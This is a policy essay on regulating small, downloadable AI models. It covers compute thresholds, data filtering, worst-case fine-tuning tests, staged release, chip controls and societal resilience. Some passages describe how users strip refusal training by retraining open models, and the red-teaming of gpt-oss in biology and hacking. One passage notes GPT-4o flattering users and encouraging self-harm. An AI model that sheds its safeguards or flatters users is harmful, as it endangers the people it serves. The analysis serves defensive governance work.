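Lowering the compute threshold enough to stop small models from being used for online fraud and disinformation would first stop ordinary research and business uses. Puri estimated the computing power behind several kinds of these harmful campaigns and behind five ordinary jobs: recognising objects for self-driving cars, predicting the structure of proteins, transcribing calls, detecting spam and training a recommendation system. By these estimates, each ordinary job needed more compute than any of the harmful campaigns.

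This is a strong argument against controlling misuse by restricting access to chips, which is the kind of limit Puri mainly had in mind. It applies only partly to training thresholds, because Puri compared the compute that people use to carry out a task, while the EU and the American states count the compute that a developer used to train a model. A hospital that runs a protein model all year doesn't add to anyone's training total. A training threshold also triggers duties and doesn't by itself forbid anything, so a lower one would be a burden only to the extent that those duties are heavy.

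To put the 8B Llama in the EU's systemic-risk class, the European Commission would have to lower the training-compute threshold from 10²⁵ to below 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, by a factor of about 14. That would also cover Qwen3-8B, the Swiss open model Apertus, and many models that do nothing unusual. The Commission faced a similar problem with its lower threshold, the one for general-purpose models. It raised that threshold from its first proposal to 10²³ FLOP because its examples of models below that level came from academics and non-profit groups who had trained them only for research.

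Some of the duties would also work poorly for small models that anyone can download. Protecting such a model from theft achieves little, and incident reports would still miss much of what happens on users' own machines. Evaluating the model before release would still be useful, perhaps more so than for a hosted model, because the developer can't withdraw it once people have downloaded it. That is a good reason to test some small models, chosen for what they can do, but not to test every model above a much lower compute threshold.

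### What the critics say

*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), by the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker, is the best-known critique. Hooker argues that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed threshold to work. Better data, better training methods and extra compute when the model runs can all make a model more capable without adding much to its training compute. By then, some small models already outperformed much larger ones from a year or two before. Hooker suggests adjusting thresholds as models change and measuring risk by combining compute with other indicators.

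In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord focuses on the compute a model uses when it runs. If a model gets better results by reasoning for longer or making more attempts, its training compute is only a partial measure of what it can do. Two people can get very different abilities from the same model, depending on how much compute they use for each answer. Ord argues that rapid growth in this use of compute could derail governance based on training-compute thresholds.

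Others worry about how companies will behave near the threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* mentions a fear that SB 53 creates a "regulatory cliff", where a small difference in compute or revenue brings a large difference in duties. A company might then keep a model's training compute just below 10²⁶ operations, or report its compute in the most favourable way.

Most of these criticisms have little to do with small models, because they would still apply if every useful model needed a data centre.

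Better training methods would still undermine a fixed threshold. If the compute needed for some ability fell threefold each year, an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP at first would take 3.7 × 10²³ after three years, whether the developer spent it on a large model or a small one. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 already stay below the EU's upper threshold, though neither is small. The cliff would also remain, because it concerns companies with enough money to approach 10²⁶ FLOP, and the developer of an 8-billion-parameter model is far below that level.

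Ord's argument doesn't depend on small models either, since large hosted models can also reason for longer. Small models do gain a lot from repeated sampling, because each attempt takes little compute. But Ord also points out that inference scaling makes open weights less important, which is partly reassuring. If the best results take a huge amount of compute per task, the weights are of limited use to someone with one graphics card.

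That reassurance weakens if developers use the extra compute during training. Distillation can teach a small model to reach, in fewer steps, the answers that a large model reached by long reasoning. The long reasoning then happens once, in the data centre, and anyone can benefit from it by running the small model at home. The EU's rule on synthetic data would count the compute used for that reasoning if the developer reported it properly and didn't publish the data.

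Two criticisms do depend mainly on small models. The first is that nobody counts the teacher's training compute when a model is distilled, and the student is usually smaller than the teacher. The second is that some harms need only modest ability. A model can write convincing scam messages in forty languages without being among the world's best, so no threshold aimed at the best models will include it. Even here, a model's small size matters less than whether it runs locally. A hosted model that writes scam messages is just as far below 10²⁵ FLOP, but its host can at least see the messages.

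### Thresholds as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler gave the main defence of these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which shares its title with the later study for the Commission. They accept that compute is an imperfect sign of risk, but argue that it is the best available way to pick out models that deserve a closer look, because it tends to rise with ability, developers can estimate it before training, and it is cheap to measure. They say regulators should then use other evidence, such as tests of dangerous abilities, to decide what a developer must do.

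If the threshold is meant to identify the most capable models, it should exclude the 8B Llama. Criticizing that exclusion is fair only if someone treats the threshold as a test of whether a model is safe.

The California Legislature took the same view when it passed SB 53. It wanted to follow the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Most misuse of today's small models would fall far short of that. But the legislature also found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that those risks might require another law.

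California reviews the definitions in SB 53 every year, and the first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), lists which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape how the law works. The review is unlikely to bring in small models, because the law tells officials to keep the definition of a frontier model at the frontier and to prefer tests that outsiders can verify. As leading developers use more compute, both instructions favour raising the threshold. SB 53 encourages but does not require frontier developers to report serious incidents with their smaller models.

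Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, however far its training compute falls below the 10²⁵ threshold. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The panel held its second regular meeting on 23 November (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). The provider of a designated model has the same duties as if the model had passed the threshold, and must wait at least six months before asking the Commission to reconsider.

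This answers the critics fairly well for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which can be near the frontier despite a low training-compute total. It helps less with models that run on personal hardware. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including benchmark results, the model's autonomy and its number of registered users. The Act presumes a high impact if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to the model. A hosted service can count its customers, but people who download a model don't appear on any register, so it could be widely used in Europe without clearly meeting that test.

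The capability test has a deeper problem, because the Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time and expects the required level to rise. The laptop-sized model that matched GPT-5's medium setting after eight months, for example, was by then well behind the best closed models. A local model that gains a dangerous ability eight months after the first model to have it can therefore fall short of the standard that the first model would have met. The Commission would then have to rely on the local model's impact, which is easiest to demonstrate after the harm has happened.

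## Safeguards that do not depend on watching each use

By the time a local model has clearly caused harm, people may have made thousands of copies that nobody can recall. Developers can act much earlier, when they choose the model's training data.

### Filtering the training data

Anyone who downloads a model can run it without the filters that a hosting company would put around it. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can undo this by retraining the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that even when safeguards were designed to survive retraining, outside testers have overcome them within several hundred steps (updates to the parameters). It should be harder to teach a model knowledge it never had than to undo its training to refuse.

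*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Some learned from ordinary text and others from text filtered to remove material related to biological weapons. The filter could work in two stages.

1. Software searched every document for terms on a warning list. About 92% of the documents in the main training run passed this check and needed no further review.
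2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and rejected those that seemed to contain the unwanted knowledge.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped everything the word list caught.

O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the classifier took 0.83% as much compute as training the model. The compute needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, while the compute needed for training depends on the amount of text times the number of parameters. Overtraining therefore doesn't change this percentage, but making the model smaller raises it. The same filter would add about 19% to the training compute of a 300-million-parameter phone model. But a developer who trains models of several sizes on the same text has to filter it only once.

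The team tested the models' knowledge with a public set of questions about biology facts that are fairly harmless but related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so the team removed questions that models could answer by such tricks. In a harder version, where the model couldn't compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general tests hardly changed.

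The team then tried to teach the missing knowledge back. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards withstood. They also held up when the team retrained them on ordinary encyclopedia articles, which quickly broke the safeguard used for comparison. Many people retrain user-run models for innocent reasons and could remove a weaker safeguard by accident.

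These are good results, but someone determined could afford to overcome the protection. The retraining took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, so computing costs wouldn't deter many people. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be the bigger obstacle, since collecting it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts.

It is also unclear how well the method would work for a modern small model. Meta trained the 8B Llama on 27 times as much text, so a filter with the same error rate would let through 27 times as much dangerous material. The general tests left out virology because it overlaps too much with the removed material, so their scores wouldn't show if a filtered model were less useful to a medical student.

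Filtering is also limited because a search tool can make up for some of what a model hasn't learned. The filtered models answered well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. The researchers point out that a person could use the same search tool without the model.

The other limit is that filtering seems to work for precise technical knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. This limit is more serious for the harms that small models can already do. Puri cites an experiment in which open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. No developer could remove every example of persuasive writing and still have a useful language model, so filtering does little about our marketing agency's fake reviews or about scam messages.

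### Moonshot's attempt to limit hacking skills

Hacking falls between these cases because it requires both specialised knowledge and ordinary programming. Moonshot tried to separate the two in Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company removed cyber-related material from the model's training text and practice tasks but kept general coding skills.

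Moonshot also trained a similar version without these cuts, which makes the effect easy to see. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
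| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. But the released model improved on Kimi K3 by 48 percentage points, compared with 57 without the cuts, so filtering removed only about a sixth of the gain. Most of the hacking ability apparently came from training that Moonshot wanted to keep.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the cuts came too late to affect what K3 had already learned. Filtering from the start might work better, but Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate abilities as closely linked as attacking and defending software.

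Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly three trillion parameters, far too many for personal hardware, but a developer could filter the training data for a laptop-sized model in the same way, and every copy would keep the effect. If the developer also uses distillation, the filter has to cover the teacher's text too, or the student could learn from it what the filter removed.

### Testing the worst version others could make

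After training a model, a developer has to decide whether to release its weights. Ordinary safety tests measure how the developer's own version behaves, including how often it refuses requests. If anyone can retrain the model, the developer also needs to know what it could do after others have modified it.

OpenAI ran this kind of test before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played the part of a skilled attacker with a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained one version of the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking, and made sure refusals didn't hide what the models could do.

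They compared the results with OpenAI's "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives people without expertise meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged its closed model o3 to be below "High".

- In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the others. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than the open model DeepSeek R1.
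- In hacking, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Retraining helped little, mostly because the model managed its time and tools badly.

In the hacking test, Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve three-quarters of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. An attacker searching public code for flaws on their own computer can make that many attempts, but hundreds of failed attempts on a company's live network would probably attract attention.

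OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the model didn't reach "High" in either area, and the company released it. OpenAI had also given some biology material only about half its usual weight in training. This had no clear effect, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a closed model of similar general ability trained with the material at full weight. Halving the material's weight is a much weaker step than removing it, so this result doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*.

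### What an irreversible release asks of a test

In April 2025, OpenAI found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users too much and sometimes encouraged self-harm, so it went back to the previous version. It couldn't have done this with gpt-oss, because people can download the models and keep their own copies. According to Casper and colleagues, people download the larger gpt-oss model more than three million times a month from Hugging Face alone.

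The result of a test for an open release has to hold for years, even as retraining methods improve and computing gets cheaper. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used fairly simple tools and a small amount of specialised data, so a later attacker might do better. A developer should therefore release a model only if it scores well below the danger level.

How risky a release looks also depends on what it is compared with. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss added little to what people could already do with other open models. But if every developer makes only this comparison, small increases can add up. Ten releases that each improve on the last by two points raise the level by 20 points, although no single release looks important. Wallace and colleagues therefore say that developers should also consider the absolute risk.

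Moonshot's stated aim has the same weakness. The company doesn't want its open models to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", but that aim still allows an open model to be as dangerous as the best closed models already are.

The main requirement is expertise. OpenAI used its own training software and specialists, which a small developer doesn't have. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer has reported such a test before release. OpenAI also concentrated on the larger gpt-oss model. It was reasonable to assume the smaller, laptop-sized one was less dangerous, but a developer that makes only small models would have no larger one to test in its place. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach "High" if progress continues.

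### Releasing a model in stages

Releasing a model's weights cannot be undone, so a developer can first offer the model only on its own servers, or only to selected testers. This lets the developer see unexpected uses and fix problems before releasing the weights.

American and British government testers examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 before the company released its weights, according to TechInformed. In a simulated attack on a company network, the model completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. But NIST, the US standards agency, reports that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting to attack software or networks. Testing before release gives a developer useful information, but the developer can still release the model.

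Moonshot planned to publish the weights of K3.1 Pro within twelve days of launching the hosted version. That may be long enough to find obvious faults, but it is probably too short for outside researchers to run a test like OpenAI's and for Moonshot to retrain the model in response.

Other forms of partial release would let the developer keep some control for longer. In a split deployment, part of the model runs on the user's device and the rest on the developer's server, so the developer can still end a user's access. But the device has to contact the server for every token. If a laptop takes 50 milliseconds to produce a token and the connection adds another 50, the speed falls by half. The user also can't run the model offline, and someone may be able to reconstruct the server's part if it is small.

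A developer could also release an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Casper and colleagues report that current methods work only on models with tens of millions of parameters. Even MNN-Pocket, with 300 million, would be too large. For now, staged release can give people time to prepare for a user-run model, but it doesn't let the developer control the model afterwards.

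### Rules based on what a model can do

Governments could require worst-case tests for some models, but they would have to choose which ones. A training-compute threshold misses small models, and when the EU designates models individually, it compares them with the most advanced ones. A law could instead set a fixed level of dangerous ability, much like OpenAI's "High", and apply to any model that reaches it. Because that level would not rise as better models appear, the law would still cover a laptop-sized model that reached it two years after the first large model did.

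Finding the models that qualify is difficult. A developer can estimate compute before training starts but can test a model's ability only once the model exists. Puri's data alone included more than 5,000 open models, and testing each as thoroughly as OpenAI tested gpt-oss would be prohibitively expensive. A regulator could run cheap tests on popular models and give the full test only to those that score high. That would work for well-known releases but miss a version that someone retrains and shares privately.

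Developers would also have a reason not to search thoroughly for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring extra duties. Casper and colleagues warn that without common standards, developers may add superficial safeguards that only make test results look better. Independent testers would reduce this problem, as long as they can retrain the model themselves.

### Rules based on the company

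In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the largest developers as companies, identified by a measure such as annual spending on AI research and development, with $1 billion as an illustrative threshold. They argued partly that some risks come from how a company works, including its security and its internal use of unreleased models, and that a rule about individual models can miss these risks.

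Such a rule could cover a large company's small models, but only if its duties apply to everything the company releases. Most of the duties in California's SB 53 don't apply that broadly, so they don't cover Google's Gemma 4. A broader rule could require Google to run a worst-case test before every open release, whatever the model's size.

Even the broader rule would not cover a small company's models. Suppose a start-up trains a 30-billion-parameter model on 36 trillion tokens, which takes 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the speed Meta achieved with its 70B Llama and a price of $2 per chip-hour, the computing would cost about $14 million. Even if salaries, data and failed experiments made the project ten times as expensive, the start-up would spend far less than $1 billion.

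| Model | Compute above 10²⁶ FLOP | Dangerous ability in tests | Company spending above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company's leading model | Covered | Covered if it has the ability | Covered |
| Large company's harmless 30B model | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if the rule applies to all its models |
| Start-up's dangerous 30B model | Not covered | Covered once someone tests it | Not covered |
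| Hobbyist's dangerous retrained copy | Not covered | Covered in principle, if anyone finds it | Not covered |

Only the ability test identifies the two dangerous small models. But a company-based rule is much easier to apply, because a regulator can find a billion-dollar company without testing any models. It would also cover the developers of some of the most popular small models. Ball and Ramakrishnan designed their proposal for the most advanced developers, so failing to cover the start-up is a fault only if lawmakers expect the proposal to deal with small models too.

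### Controls built into chips

Every local model needs a chip, so some proposals would put controls on chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways to govern AI through hardware and the companies that supply it. Most target large training runs in data centres. The last column of the table below covers what some of them could do about a model on a home computer.

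| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Effect on a home computer |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies refuse customers | Currently deployable | None, since the user doesn't need a cloud company |
| Export controls | Currently deployable | Little, since ordinary computers and older chips remain on sale |
| Monitoring of electricity use | Currently deployable for rough detection | None, since one graphics card uses too little power to stand out |
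| Software that checks where a chip is | Near-term | Could show where a card is, but not what it is doing |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D | Could limit how much someone uses a model, but not for what |
| Off-switches that need a renewed licence | Requires R&D | Could disable a card, including for games and other work |
| Limits on connections between chips | Speculative | None, if the model fits on one chip |

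Existing mechanisms mostly rely on cloud companies, borders or large buildings. Those that could reach a home computer need years of development. Ansari cites an estimate that a system for counting operations would take 18 months to four years to build, and that it would take another four years for enough people to have the new chips. If work began now, they would have them between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

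Older chips would still work in the meantime. Puri calculates that ten Nvidia V100s, data-centre chips from 2017, would provide more computing power than the highest estimate for any of the harmful campaigns studied. Ten cost a few thousand dollars second-hand.

A more basic problem is that a chip only performs arithmetic, so it cannot distinguish harmful uses from harmless ones. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 4.8 trillion operations to write a 300-token message, whether the message is a scam or a personal letter. Puri's comparison of harmful campaigns with ordinary jobs suggests that a limit low enough to stop a scammer would also stop many other users.

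A chip could block any model that lacks an approved digital signature. Phone makers already control much of what runs on their devices, so they could probably do this first. But Casper and colleagues think that tying models to secure hardware would help only in niche cases, partly because it needs specialised equipment. The owner of a phone or graphics card also has physical access to it and unlimited time to attack its protections. Ansari notes that researchers keep finding flaws in the secure areas of small devices.

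Even if such a system worked, it would let a government or manufacturer decide which programs people may run on their own computers. Countries that import chips would have reason to fear that the country controlling the licences could disable their chips. These drawbacks are hard to justify for consumer devices, since the controls would achieve so little.

### Using the time before small models catch up

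If dangerous abilities eventually reach personal hardware, the remaining option is to make them less harmful when they arrive. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) why there may be time to prepare. As training becomes more efficient, more people can afford to build a model with a given ability, but large developers can use the same efficiency to build a more capable one. New abilities should therefore appear first at the developers who spend the most on computing and spread to others later.

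Those developers can look for dangerous abilities and warn others, while governments and companies build defences. This works only if noticing an ability and putting a defence in place takes less time than the ability takes to spread. Models that run on a gaming card are at least six months behind the best closed models. If a leading developer takes two months to recognise a new danger and tell the right people, defenders have at least four months to prepare.

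That can be enough for a web browser, which updates itself on most computers within days or weeks, but not for a hospital scanner or factory controller that runs old software and can't easily be switched off. Moonshot argues that open models help here, because more organisations can use them to inspect their own software, including older systems that get little attention. This is plausible, but a hospital that finds a flaw in its scanner still has to fix or replace it.

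Biological threats are even harder to defend against. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. Production and vaccination took much longer. A six-month warning would be useful only if laboratories, factories and stockpiles were already in place. Other defences target the physical steps an attacker needs. Companies that make DNA, for instance, can check orders for dangerous sequences, which works whether or not the customer used AI. But an attacker can order from a supplier that doesn't check carefully, and getting every supplier to take part could take years. Data filtering and cautious release are therefore most valuable for delaying biological threats while these defences are built.

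The argument also assumes that the danger begins with large developers, which isn't always true. Puri gives the example of DeepNude, a 2019 app that made fake nude pictures of women. It used a variant of pix2pix, an image model light enough to run on ordinary hardware. Because the harmful use didn't need a leading model, there was no period when only a few large companies had this ability.

### Making society more resilient

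In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and urge governments to reform their institutions. Resilience means that people and organisations can withstand an attack or recover from it, no matter who made the model or where it runs.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a persuasive email. A model can't determine whether the person who asks for one wants to sell shoes or steal a password, so they prefer defences such as email filters and browser warnings. Singapore's scam detector and simple payment rules work on the same principle. In 2023, companies lost $2.9 billion to fraud in which criminals used business email to trick staff into sending payments, according to FBI figures that Puri cites. Requiring employees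 to phone a known number before changing a supplier's bank details can stop this fraud, however convincing the AI-written email is.

When developers save money by releasing a model without expensive safeguards, people who gain nothing from the model pay for resilience. A large bank can afford new checks, but a village shop or a retired person may not hear about them. Governments could move some of the cost back to developers, for example by making large ones contribute to shared defences, although that would miss a start-up with a dangerous 30-billion-parameter model.

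Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on the abilities of models. This is reassuring if a harmful use needs a large organisation that adapts slowly, but defenders often work in large organisations too. A criminal with a laptop can change models in an afternoon, while a hospital has to approve a budget, test new equipment and train its staff.

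Resilience is also weakest when the harm needs no later step that someone could block. A bank can delay a payment and a DNA supplier can refuse an order, but a fake sexual image can hurt someone as soon as another person sees it. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Websites can remove these images and police can pursue the people who make them, but only after the images exist. The developer's early choices therefore matter most here, since a model trained without sexual images would be harder to adapt for this purpose.
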